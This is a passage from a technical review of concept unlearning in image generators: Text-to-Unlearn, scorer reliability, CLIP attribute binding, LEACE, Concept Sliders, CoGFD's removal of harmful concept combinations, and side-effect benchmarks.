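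An altered generator may also still produce the feature from codes that training didn't cover. After removing purple hair, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues trained a new mapper to find codes that would bring it back, but the generator still could not produce it. Their older mappers for other edits, such as "Taylor Swift", continued to work. The new mapper's failure is better evidence of removal than the scores on the original mapper's faces, since those faces come from the kind of codes used in training. However, the evidence consists only of example pictures, and only for purple hair.

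Moon and colleagues attacked their own method with a stronger search, making small changes to each of 10,000 codes to bring bangs back. The share of faces with bangs rose from 0.96% to 5.54%, higher than the original generator's 3.54% without an attack. The original generator reached 14.28% under the same attack, so the unlearning had made bangs harder to find but had not eliminated them.

For people, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues used the ArcFace face-recognition network on 5,000 samples. Lower scores mean that less of the person remains.

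| Person removed | Baseline | Text-to-Unlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| Donald Trump | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Tupac Shakur | 0.88 | 0.5 |

Text-to-Unlearn did better in each case, though noticeably less well for Shakur than for the other two.

They also left out parts of the training loss to see what each contributes. Unlearning was strongest only with both similarity terms included, even though these terms partly work against the removal. A batch of eight faces worked best for the reference direction and for choosing the layers.

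### How far to trust the scorers

None of the degrees of unlearning involves a human judge. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared VQAScore with human labels on pictures from five diffusion models, using difficult prompts that at least one model got right and at least one got wrong. Counting a score above 0.9 as a "yes", VQAScore agreed with the human labels only 57.7% of the time on average. Agreement was highest, at 84%, on whether colours were attached to the right objects, which is reassuring for "purple hair" but is little evidence of how well VQAScore recognises anger.

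Hayes and colleagues also found that, for some kinds of error, question-answering models are more likely to confirm a prompt when their input includes it. The VQAScore question always contains the phrase, so this bias should raise the scores before unlearning, after unlearning and for random faces. Some of it therefore cancels out in the ratio, but it also narrows the gap between edited and random faces, so small errors affect the result more.

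Other comparisons of scorers have mixed results. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that CLIP-FlanT5 distinguishes between generators less well than GPT-4o does, but shows similar trends. *JoLT* (2026) compared nine measures of how well pictures match long prompts and found strong correlations only between variants of the same measure. The makeup scores show a similar pattern, with the two versions of VQAScore giving 0.89 and 0.86 and BLIP-2 giving 0.51.

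The scorers also aren't fully independent of the training, because CLIP-FlanT5 and LLaVA-1.5 both process pictures with a CLIP image encoder, and CLIP supplied the training signal. If the generator learned changes that shift CLIP's embeddings without removing the feature, these two scorers might not detect that the feature is still there. The example pictures make a complete failure of this kind unlikely, but they can't show how often it happens across 1,000 faces.

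### Which "curly long hair" disappeared?

"Curly long hair" is the only multi-attribute prompt that Nagasubramaniam and colleagues scored, and they always scored it as a whole phrase. All the faces in the test came from a mapper meant to give them hair that is both curly and long. A lower score shows that these faces match the phrase less well, but not which property they lost or whether the generator can still draw short curls and long straight hair.

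The earlier example with γ = 0.75 illustrates the problem. Suppose that a scorer gives "curly long hair" 0.80 for faces with both properties, 0.35 for faces with just one and 0.20 for faces with neither, and that the random faces all have neither. If unlearning straightens all the hair but leaves it long, every face scores 0.35. If it removes both properties from three quarters of the faces and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.35. The degree of unlearning is 0.75 in both cases, although in the second a quarter of the faces still have long curls.

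A full histogram of the scores would separate these two cases, provided the scorer gives intermediate values. *DEPICT* (2026) found that VQAScore gives nearly all-or-nothing scores with Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer question-answering model. Such a scorer may score a face with long straight hair as a definite "yes" or "no", and the histogram would not show the partial change.

The experiment shows that one phrase can greatly reduce a look that combines two properties. It doesn't establish the broader claim that a single prompt removes "multiple undesired features", because short curls and long straight hair would have to disappear too. It also doesn't establish that the prompt removes only the combination, because those two hairstyles would have to remain.

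Nobody seems to have published a replication or a follow-up that fills this gap by December 2026. Later work on face generators, such as *SUGAR* and *LEGATO*, concentrates on removing people. The missing test would not need new technology:

1. Use the original generator to make four groups of faces, with hair that is curly and long, curly and short, straight and long, or straight and short. StyleCLIP's published examples already include a mapper for each combination.
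2. Feed the same codes to the altered generator.
3. Ask people, or two separate classifiers, whether the hair in each picture is curly and whether it is long.
4. Train new mappers on the altered generator to see whether it can still produce each combination from other codes.

The groups that the generator can still produce would show whether it has unlearned the combination, both properties, or mainly one of them. Short straight hair serves as a control because no reading of the prompt involves removing it, so any change there is damage. Asking about curl and length separately would also show what replaced the long curls.

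"Surprised" needs a similar test with open-mouthed surprise, closed-mouthed surprise and laughter as separate groups. Text captions describe such differences poorly. *FED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for editing facial expressions, has a model score each edited face against the written instruction and against a reference photograph of the intended expression, then averages the two scores. Reference photographs of several kinds of surprise would let researchers test for the expression without equating it with an open mouth.

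## Face attributes that CLIP does not keep apart

Text-to-Unlearn relies on CLIP alone to connect a phrase such as "curly long hair" to images. If CLIP does not separate what the phrase describes from something else, the generator can lose more than the developer named. CLIP sometimes matches adjectives to the wrong nouns, and it also associates traits that often occur in the same people, such as grey hair and wrinkles.

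### Captions as bags of words

Attribute binding means matching each property to the right object. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested it by pairing photographs with two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose the right caption in 62% of 28,748 tests, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP, another image-text model, was right in 88%.

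CLIP's training does little to teach it to use word order. For each picture, it has to find the true caption among 32,768, and few of the false ones are likely to contain the same words in a different arrangement, so the words alone are usually enough to identify the true one. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard datasets, most models still matched captions to pictures almost as well as before.

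Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's embeddings do contain information about which colour belongs to which shape. They used computer-generated scenes with two coloured shapes and trained a simple linear classifier to read one shape's colour from the embedding. It was right 96% of the time for images and 100% for texts, compared with about 12% for guessing. But when CLIP had to match a picture with either "red cube and blue sphere" or "blue cube and red sphere", it was right only 58% of the time. The fault is therefore in how CLIP compares image and text embeddings. Multiplying the text embeddings by one trained matrix, with CLIP unchanged, raised the figure to 95%. On real photographs the gain was much smaller, from 63% to 69%.

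In Text-to-Unlearn, binding errors should therefore arise mostly in the latent mapper, which learns by comparing images with the phrase. The loss that later changes the generator compares images only with other images. A phrase like "curly long hair" is fairly safe because both adjectives describe the same noun, so little is lost if CLIP treats the phrase as a bag of words. "Grey beard and brown hair" would be riskier, since CLIP might match it equally well to a brown beard and grey hair. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues didn't score a prompt of this kind.

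### Traits that come together

Even a phrase with one adjective can change other traits too. A second editing method in StyleCLIP adjusts individual channels of StyleGAN2, the internal settings that control details of the picture. For each channel, it takes the dot product, in CLIP's image space, of the change the channel causes and the change the developer wants. If the product's absolute value reaches a chosen threshold, the method adjusts the channel in proportion to the product; otherwise, it leaves the channel unchanged.

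Patashnik and colleagues found that the prompt "grey hair" changed only the hair colour when the threshold was high, but also changed wrinkles and the shape of the face when it was lower. Changing the channels for wrinkles evidently moves a picture somewhat closer to "grey hair" in CLIP's space.

*Revealing Directions for Text-guided 3D Face Editing* (2024) describes edits of hair length that also changed people's age, probably because thin hair and old age occur together in the data. Using a threshold to filter out the associated changes made the edit more precise, but limited how far the main attribute could change.

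### Erasing one attribute from an embedding

A natural remedy is to find the part of an embedding that represents the unwanted attribute and delete it. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for doing this. Its aim is that no linear classifier, which adds up the numbers in an embedding with fixed weights, can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the average embedding is the same with and without the attribute. Among all the linear corrections that make the averages equal, it then chooses the one that changes the embeddings least:

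$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the direction that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Suppose, as an invented example, that we have embeddings of ten faces in which the first number measures smiling and the second measures high cheekbones, and that the two usually occur together. If we use LEACE to erase the cheekbones, its formula for these faces reduces to r(x) = x − (x₂ − 0.5)(0.6, 1), which also changes the smiling number.

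| Kind of face | Number of faces | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, high cheekbones | 4 | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Smiling, other cheekbones | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) |
| Not smiling, high cheekbones | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) |
| Not smiling, other cheekbones | 4 | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) |

The second number is now the same for every face. The first averages 0.5 both for faces with high cheekbones and for the others, so a linear classifier can't use it to predict cheekbones. But among the smiling faces, those with high cheekbones are at 0.7 and the one without is at 1.3. Anyone who knows that a person is smiling can therefore tell perfectly from the embedding whether they have high cheekbones. A non-linear classifier can do this without that information, because it can learn that −0.3 and 0.7 mean high cheekbones. The smile signal is also weaker, since the average gap between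 smiling and other faces has shrunk from 1 to 0.64.

### 85 pairs of face attributes

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when the two attributes are associated. A score for smiling that ignores cheekbones would still be higher on average for people with high cheekbones, because more of them are smiling. LEACE removes any such difference in averages, so a linear score that still detects smiles must compensate, for example by ranking smiling people with high cheekbones below smiling people without them.

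This is why He and colleagues distinguish between two measures of what can be recovered from an embedding. Unconditional leakage is how well a classifier recovers the erased attribute across all faces. Conditional leakage is how well it does so among faces with the same value of the attribute to be kept, such as smiling. The distinction matters because knowing whether a face is smiling helps predict its cheekbones, whatever else the embedding contains.

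Both measures use the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recovery. Let β be the share of people with the erased attribute who also have the kept one, minus the share of people without the erased attribute who have the kept one. A classifier that uses only the kept attribute can then reach an AUROC of up to 1/2 + |β|/2. In the CelebA photographs, β is 0.684 when high cheekbones are erased and smiling is kept, so the smile alone gives an AUROC of 0.842 for high cheekbones.

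He and colleagues chose 100 pairs of CelebA attributes in advance and kept the 85 with enough pictures of all four combinations. They used LEACE to erase an attribute from the embeddings of CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and two image encoders that learn from pictures without captions, DINOv2 and MAE. They then trained classifiers to recover it from the altered embeddings, and tested them on people who were not in the training data for either LEACE or the classifiers.

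- A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the mathematics guarantees. On new people it scored between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder.
- A small neural network, which is non-linear, scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on new people.
- Between 91.5% (MAE) and 97.3% (DINOv2) of the conditional leakage remained. For CLIP the figure was 96.3%.

Most of this leakage occurs because LEACE removes a single direction per attribute, and the neural network detects traces of the attribute elsewhere. The conflict between associated attributes is not the main source, since many of the 85 pairs are almost unrelated and the unconditional and conditional scores differed by only about 0.003 on average. The effect of the conflict can be seen when a linear classifier is also given the kept attribute. With CLIP, this classifier scored 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the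 most strongly associated third.

### From embeddings to a generator

He and colleagues edited CLIP embeddings and did not alter an image generator. The photographs were unchanged, so the attributes remained visible in them. The embeddings also came from a stage just before the space that images and texts share, whereas Text-to-Unlearn uses the shared space. The leakage figures therefore do not estimate how often an altered generator would still draw an attribute.

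*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a generative model by deleting one concept direction from its internal signals is a special case of LEACE if those signals average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Like LEACE, such steering therefore isn't guaranteed to remove non-linear traces of the concept. The proof doesn't cover Text-to-Unlearn, because that method changes the model's weights instead.

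CLIP similarity is a linear measure, because it compares each image embedding with the single vector of a phrase. A low similarity after unlearning shows that the pictures have moved away from that vector, but other signs of the attribute may remain. A direction between the averages of two groups of faces includes whatever else distinguishes the groups. In the example with ten faces, the difference between the averages for faces with high cheekbones and the other faces is (0.6, 1), which includes a good deal of smiling. Moon and colleagues compute this kind of difference between latent codes, and their participants often saw other features change along with glasses.

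Text-to-Unlearn avoids part of this problem by comparing each face with an edited copy of itself. The only unwanted traits in its direction are therefore those the mapper adds, such as wrinkles when it adds grey hair.

### Naming what must stay

TC-LEACE, the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, makes the averages equal within each group, smiling and non-smiling. In the example, every smiling face would end up at (1, 0.8) and every other face at (0, 0.2). The embedding would preserve the smile completely and contain no information about cheekbones beyond what the smile provides. The method needs labels for both attributes, so the developer has to specify what to keep as well as what to remove.

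Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, applied the same idea to diffusion models, using only text. A slider is a small add-on to the weights that strengthens or weakens one attribute. Users can adjust it or take it out, so it is not unlearning in the strict sense. The training target resembles that of Erased Stable Diffusion, but contains a list P of concepts to protect:

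$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(x_t, c_t) + \eta \sum_{p \in P} \big[\epsilon(x_t, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon(x_t, (c_-, p))\big]$$

For an age slider, c_t is "person", c₊ is "old person" and c₋ is "young person". If P contains "male" and "female", the target compares old men with young men and old women with young women.

Suppose the first number in a prediction represents age and the second represents a masculine appearance. If "old person" gives (0.9, 0.7) and "young person" gives (0.1, 0.3), the difference is (0.8, 0.4), and a slider trained on it would make people look both older and more masculine. If "old man" gives (0.9, 0.9) and "young man" gives (0.1, 0.9), the difference is (0.8, 0), because the second numbers cancel out. The same happens for women if the predictions for "old woman" and "young woman" have the same second number.

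In 2,500 test images, an age slider trained without a list of attributes to protect changed the person's apparent race or gender 36% of the time. With the list, this fell to 10%, and the change in age became slightly stronger. Gandikota and colleagues show sliders for "surprised", "curly hair" and "long hair" too, but measured this interference only for age. They consider having to choose what to protect a weakness and would prefer an automatic method.

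### Traits missing from the list

A protected list can't cover a side effect that nobody expected. *VIBE* (2026) used Concept Sliders to make training examples for an image editor, and had to add its own checks. It required every edit to preserve the person's gender, and limited the change in age to three years unless age was being edited.

*Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate* tries to build the list of protected attributes automatically. It collects the real images that CLIP rates closest to the editing text, counts which other attributes appear most often in them, and adds a training penalty for changing those attributes. This can reveal associations that a developer would overlook, but it can find only attributes that it checks for, and it relies on CLIP to choose the images. The same penalty could in principle be used to train Text-to-Unlearn's mapper, which has no such list and relies on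 the face-recognition term to limit side effects.

### Traits that overlap

Knowing the attributes in advance doesn't fully separate them either. In *CompSlider*, Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025) trained one network to control 16 fixed attributes with sliders, including age, smile, surprise and anger. They attribute entanglement between attributes to combinations that are too common or too rare in the training pictures, so they also trained on random combinations. A classifier had to recover the slider settings from the network's output, which penalized the network when one slider disturbed another.

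In a test of four emotions and age, moving one slider affected another of these attributes 27.2% of the time with Concept Sliders and 14.0% of the time with CompSlider. Part of the gap may come from the two systems' different underlying generators. *SliderEdit++* (2026) addresses the same problem in an image editor by training the changes from different sliders to be at right angles to each other.

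Protecting an attribute can make a large difference when it is strongly associated with the one being erased. In a second experiment, on chest X-rays, He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube while trying to preserve the diagnosis of a collapsed lung (β was about 0.77). Ordinary LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while TC-LEACE, which was given the diagnosis as an attribute to preserve, lowered it only to 0.865. TC-LEACE did not remove the tube information more thoroughly, since conditional leakage was practically the same with both methods (0.771 for LEACE and 0.767 for TC-LEACE).

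When two attributes are strongly associated, there are also few examples from which to learn the difference between them. Only about 1% of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so TC-LEACE had to estimate one of its directions from roughly 100 images. A text-based list has a similar weakness, because it depends on the generator's predictions for combinations that may be rare in its training data.

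Some traits overlap physically as well as statistically. A smile lifts the cheeks, which probably explains much of the link between smiling and high cheekbones in CelebA. A developer who removes "smiling" but protects "high cheekbones" is therefore protecting part of what a smile looks like. Removing the smile completely has to change the cheeks, so a method that strictly preserves the cheekbones may leave a half-smile.

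## "Kids drink wine": removing a combination and keeping its parts

A generator can easily draw children without wine and wine without children, unlike smiles and high cheekbones, which overlap on the face. It should therefore be possible to remove only pictures of children drinking wine and keep both concepts. Nie and colleagues built CoGFD (Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling) for such cases. It changes the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and treats the target prompt as a conjunction, so only pictures that contain all the parts need to be removed.

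The generator should stop producing images of a whole theme, such as underage drinking, but still draw other themes about as well as before. "Kids drink wine" is one way to express that theme, and "boys drink beer" is another. CoGFD therefore has to find the other combinations that express the theme and remove them without making the generator worse at drawing children or wine separately.

### From one phrase to a graph

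Two copies of GPT-4 do the first part of the work. One, the Generator, receives the theme and the combination and answers five questions:

1. Which concepts make up the combination?
2. Which narrower combinations does it include?
3. Which other combination is closest to it in meaning, given the theme?
4. Which narrower concepts does each part include?
5. Which concept is closest in meaning to each part?

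The other copy, the Reviewer, looks for mistakes and tells the Generator how to fix them, until it finds no more. The procedure then picks one of the new combinations at random, has the two agents expand that one as well, and adds the result to the graph. Nie and colleagues allowed two rounds of expansion for harmful themes. For "kids drink wine", the agents produced these entries:

| Entry | Closest in meaning | Included |
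|---|---|---|
| Kids drink wine (parts: kid, drink, wine) | children consume wine | child consumes alcohol, youth drinks alcoholic beverages, minor imbibes wine, juvenile consumes alcoholic drink |
| Kid | child | infant, toddler, preschooler, school-age child, adolescent |
| Drink | consume | consume liquid, sip, imbibe, gulp |
| Wine | alcohol | alcoholic beverage, red wine, white wine, rosé, sparkling wine |

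The Reviewer corrected one of the Generator's phrases, "youth drinks beverage", which would have trained the model to avoid teenagers drinking lemonade. It didn't catch that wine isn't equivalent to alcohol, or that "child consumes alcohol" is broader than "kids drink wine", not narrower. The second mistake is useful because the theme also covers beer, and a strictly narrower list would contain only kinds of wine.

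### A loss with two opposite demands

Training compares the changing model with a frozen copy of the original. For any prompt p, the distance D adds up how much their noise predictions differ over the early denoising steps:

$$D(p) = \sum_{\text{early } t} \|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, p) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, p)\|$$

For a combination m with the parts c₁ to c_k, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\,D(c_1) + \dots + D(c_k)}.$$

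The first term shrinks as the model's response to "kids drink wine" moves away from the original response. The second term grows if the model's responses to "kid", "drink" or "wine" move away from the originals. Nie and colleagues set α to 0.1 and change only the cross-attention weights. Each training step draws several combinations from the graph, so the model also learns to avoid the variants the agents found.

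At the start the two models agree, so every distance is 0 and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Suppose D(m) then rises to 2 while the distances for the parts add up to only 0.05. The loss falls to 0.1 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 1.051, or about 0.96. If the distances for the parts also added up to 2, the loss would be about 6.66. Increasing D(m) can lower the loss by at most 0.1, but damage to the parts can raise it without limit, so the formula strongly favours protecting the parts over removing the combination.

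The formula contains no anchor. Any response that differs from the original lowers the first term, so the formula does not specify what the model should draw instead.

The early steps matter because a diffusion model forms the main shapes first and adds details later. By the time it draws the texture of a sleeve, the child and the glass are already in the picture. Nie and colleagues tested this by restricting the loss to different ranges of steps, which are numbered from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished picture). They used combinations of an object and a painting style, and used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the prompts.

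| Steps used in the loss | Score for the combination | Score for the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0–250 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 750–1000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 990–1000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Training on the noisiest quarter of the steps lowered the combination's score by 10.75 points and the parts' score by 1.65. Training on only the noisiest ten steps worked nearly as well. Training on the later steps damaged the parts almost as much but removed little of the combination.

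The researchers also left out one kind of relation in the graph at a time. Without the conjunction relation, the procedure can't look up the parts of a combination, so the second term has nothing to protect. The score for the parts fell to 25.02, although the combination was removed slightly more thoroughly, with a score of 20.77. Leaving out the equivalent phrases weakened the removal, raising the combination's score to 27.72, and lowered the score for the parts to 28.10.

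These scores are rough because CLIP tends to treat a prompt as a bag of words, so a picture that shows only part of a combination still gets some credit. Nie and colleagues also don't report a score for unrelated pictures, so it is hard to tell how close 22.38 is to complete removal.

### Keeping the cat and the sketch

Classifiers show more clearly what happens to the parts. UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for concept erasure, combines 20 objects with 50 painting styles and includes classifiers for both. Nie and colleagues removed 100 of these combinations, such as a cat in sketch style, and then prompted each altered model to generate the remaining ones. Some of these had the same object as the removed combination (a cat in another style), and some had the same style (a sketch of something else).

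They compared CoGFD with five other methods. Two of them, Erased Stable Diffusion and Concept Ablation, appeared earlier in the discussion of single phrases. Forget-Me-Not reduces the image's attention to the target's words, UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them, and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the target. The table shows how often the classifiers recognized the object or style that should have survived.

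| Method | Shared object | Shared style | Object, nothing shared | Style, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% | 91.4% | 89.1% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9% | 71.8% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 47.5% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 83.0% |

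SalUn kept the cats but lost most of the sketches, while Forget-Me-Not damaged objects more than styles. These two methods seem to remove a combination by damaging one of its parts. Erased Stable Diffusion damaged both, as expected, since its loss has no term to protect either. CoGFD's lead over SalUn on shared objects is small compared with the variation between runs, but only CoGFD kept both objects and styles above 90%.

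CoGFD preserves the object and the style for other prompts, but in this test it removed both from pictures made with the target prompt. Nie and colleagues continued training until the classifiers recognized neither one in those pictures, so someone who asks for a cat in sketch style gets neither a recognizable cat nor a recognizable sketch. Removing the combination only requires losing one of the two, since a cat in watercolour would already be outside the forbidden combination.

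Both methods made ordinary pictures slightly worse. On 30,000 everyday scenes, the FID rose from 14.55 to 14.91 with CoGFD and to 15.21 with Erased Stable Diffusion.

A combination can also describe a character without naming it. In one example, Stable Diffusion drew Mickey Mouse when asked for "a mouse in Disney Style", and stopped doing so after CoGFD removed that combination. The researchers show a similar result for Batman and "a strong man with a black bat". These are individual examples, and the researchers don't report how often the characters reappeared.

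### "Male with dark hair"

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) used a different method to break up a combination of facial attributes, changing one and leaving the other alone. It altered a variational autoencoder that drew small faces of 64 by 64 pixels. Like a GAN, this type of generator makes a picture from a random code in one pass. The target, men with dark hair, was defined without using text, by the labels on CelebA photographs: "male" together with either "black hair" or "brown hair".

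The method sorts the photographs into those to forget and those to retain, and calculates a gradient for each group, the direction in which changing the weights would alter the model's error on that group fastest. Call these g_f and g_r. Ordinary training on the retained photographs follows −g_r, but part of that step may also improve the model on the photographs it should forget. UNO adds a penalty proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which pushes them towards a right angle. The variant used for dark-haired men alternates this with a step that removes the shared part outright:

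$$\bar{g}_r = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{g_f \cdot g_f}\, g_f$$

If g_r = (1, 0) and g_f = (0.6, 0.8), the corrected gradient is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). It is perpendicular to g_f, so a small step along it helps the retained faces and leaves the error on the other faces roughly unchanged.

After unlearning, the codes that used to produce dark-haired men produced dark-haired women. Women and men with blond hair or hats stayed roughly the same. The model had removed the combination and kept both parts, as the conjunction requires, but it consistently changed the sex rather than the hair. Mandal and Gottwald show this in sample pictures and don't count how often it happened.

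Nothing in the loss requires a change of sex. A likely reason is that dark-haired women are much more common in the photographs than blond men, so they are the nearest kind of face that the model is still allowed to draw. Another of Mandal and Gottwald's experiments supports this. When they removed the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits, most of the 1s turned into 8s, and the codes for 8 had the longest border with those for 1.

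The replacement can bring other traits with it. When the researchers removed all male faces, the new female faces also had broader smiles, because women in the photographs tend to smile more. Even a correct removal of "male with dark hair" may have an unwelcome result. Turning these men into women might be acceptable if the developer wanted to stop imitations of a certain group of men, but it would be a serious side effect in a generator that should represent both sexes equally.

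The experiment also uses information that Text-to-Unlearn lacks. The retained photographs include blond men and dark-haired women, which show that each attribute alone is allowed. CoGFD gets similar information from the list of parts, which Text-to-Unlearn doesn't have either.

### Ten themes judged by people

CoGFD's main safety test checks whether removing one combination also removes others with the same theme. For this, Nie and colleagues built HarmfulCmb, a dataset with 100 combinations for each of ten themes. Five themes concern minors who drink, smoke, drive, use weapons or work. The others are drunk driving, weapons in schools, pregnant women who smoke, Muslims with pork, and Muslims who drink alcohol.

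ChatGPT wrote the combinations, and people kept those for which Stable Diffusion drew the intended harmful content. For each theme, the researchers gave every method one combination, such as "child drinking wine", and tested the altered model on the other 99, such as "underage teen with a cocktail". Each altered model drew five pictures per prompt, or 495 per theme. Human judges decided which pictures still showed the theme, and CoGFD produced the fewest such pictures for all ten themes.

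The ranking is consistent, but it reflects both the methods and the phrases they were given. CoGFD trained on a graph of related combinations, while the other methods received only the one phrase, and any of them might have done better with the same combinations. The test may also favour CoGFD's combinations in particular, because language models from the same family wrote both the combinations and the test prompts, and probably produced similar variations.

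Human judgement is valuable here because separate classifiers for "child" and "wine" can't detect who is drinking. But Nie and colleagues don't report how many people judged the pictures, how often they agreed or whether they knew which method made each picture. The comparison also leaves out the unaltered generator, so it shows which method was best but not what share of the harmful pictures disappeared.

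The experiments also don't check whether the altered model can draw children and wine together in a harmless picture, such as a family dinner where the parents drink wine and the children drink water, although they do check that it can still draw each separately. The dinner scene contains "kid", "drink" and "wine", so a conjunction of the three words can't distinguish it from a scene in which the children drink the wine.

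### A newer generator

Stable Diffusion v1.5 was already old when CoGFD appeared, and it often fails to draw combinations even when no concept has been removed. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested models with prompts that combine two harmless things into something offensive or dangerous, such as a syringe and white powder. Stable Diffusion v1.5 avoided the unsafe combination 41% of the time, the larger SDXL 17%, and FLUX.1 less than 2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the older models' apparent safety to their failure to draw everything in the prompt.

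A removal method thus has more to remove from a better generator. In a test on SDXL with ten pairs of concepts, CoGFD raised the share of unsafe combinations avoided from 22.75% to only 37.57%. It still protected the single concepts in those pairs, whose results barely changed (95.93% before and 95.44% after). Results for unrelated concepts fell from 88.52% to 74.48%, possibly because nothing in CoGFD's loss protects concepts outside the graph.

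An earlier version of the study covered four pairs, with very different results. For a Black man with a watermelon, a racist stereotype, avoidance rose from 0.4% to 74.2%. For a banana with milk, which the researchers classify as sexual innuendo, it rose only from 11.0% to 14.4%. Training in that version did little damage to unrelated concepts, so such damage probably depends on the pairs or the training settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods developed on small models do not separate concepts well in larger ones, and that long, complicated prompts can bring an erased combination back.

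### Who decides what belongs to a theme

A language model can infer the theme of "kids drink wine" because underage drinking is a familiar idea. The harm in "banana and milk" lies in an association that neither word contains, so unless someone also supplied the theme, the model would expand the phrase into other fruit with other drinks.

Even familiar themes have unclear boundaries. The graph for "kid" includes adolescents, but a 16-year-old may legally buy wine in Germany, while the US drinking age is 21. A generator with one set of weights can't comply with both laws. HarmfulCmb also treats "Elderly Muslim tasting pork for the first time" and "Woman in a hijab sipping from a cocktail glass" as harmful content, though both describe adults doing something legal. Some people would find such pictures insulting, and others would object to a generator that refuses to show a Muslim with a drink.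 Nie and colleagues say their dataset is limited to content about minors, which doesn't fit these themes or the one about drunk drivers.

Zhang and colleagues were more systematic. They started from the published policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, and from earlier safety benchmarks. They then had a language model propose pairs while playing people of different occupations, religions, races, ages and genders, to compensate for the researchers' cultural blind spots. Experts reduced the proposals to 51 pairs. Three expert annotators reached an agreement of 0.73, where 1 is perfect, so a fair amount of disagreement remained even after this selection. The role-playing also has limits, since a language model playing a Buddhist student may mostly repeat common assumptions about what such a person would find offensive.

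Any such list goes out of date, since a harmless pair can take on an offensive meaning through a new meme. Automatic judges also struggle with combinations they haven't seen. Zhang and colleagues trained one on their own pairs, and its scores correlated with three experts' scores at 0.83 on pictures of those pairs, but at only 0.49 on pictures from HarmfulCmb, whose combinations were new to it. Replacing Nie and colleagues' human judges with such a model would make the test cheaper but considerably less reliable.

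Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, object that CoGFD identifies related concepts from text alone, before there is a picture. A knife is harmless in a kitchen but harmful in an attack, and their method, DGSR, tries to distinguish these cases while the picture forms. It divides the user prompt into units such as "person", "cutting" and "knife", and measures which parts of the emerging picture respond to each. It links two units more strongly when the parts that respond to them are close together. A small trained network then estimates how harmful each link is. If the riskiest tenth of the links score high enough on average, DGSR weakens the attention to them.

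This could in principle distinguish a child who drinks wine from a child who sits beside an adult drinking it. Gong and colleagues report that DGSR had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 10 of 12 tests on still images. However, DGSR does not change the generator's weights, so it only steers the output. The small network also learns from pairs of descriptions that someone has labelled safe or unsafe, so people still have to decide in advance which uses of a knife or a glass of wine are acceptable.

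## "Red car" and "blue couch": testing removal by object and attribute

Nie and colleagues tested whether a generator that no longer draws children drinking wine can still draw children and wine separately. Similarly, a generator that has unlearned "blue couch" should still draw red couches and blue chairs. Saha and colleagues built a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation) to measure this for everyday objects. They found that after removal, generators can still draw many versions of the target and are worse at drawing related concepts.

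### 64 versions of every object

SEE takes 79 kinds of object from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and sorts them into 11 categories such as vehicles, furniture and food. A prompt can give an object a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic), or leave any of these out. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "an image of a car" to "an image of a small red wooden car", and 64 × 79 = 5,056 prompts in all.

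Saha and colleagues tested six removal methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4: Erased Stable Diffusion, UCE, RECE, AdvUnlearn, MACE and SPM. RECE, like UCE, edits the cross-attention weights directly. AdvUnlearn adds training against prompts designed to bring the target back, MACE is designed to remove many concepts together, and SPM adds small modules to the network. Each altered model generated four images per prompt, and CLIP and three question-answering models checked whether the concept was visible. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from the four evaluation models.

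| Method | Target still appears | Other concepts survive |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92–93% | 92% |
| UCE | 29–30% | 65–68% |
| RECE | 23–24% | 58–60% |
| MACE | 26–29% | 55–58% |
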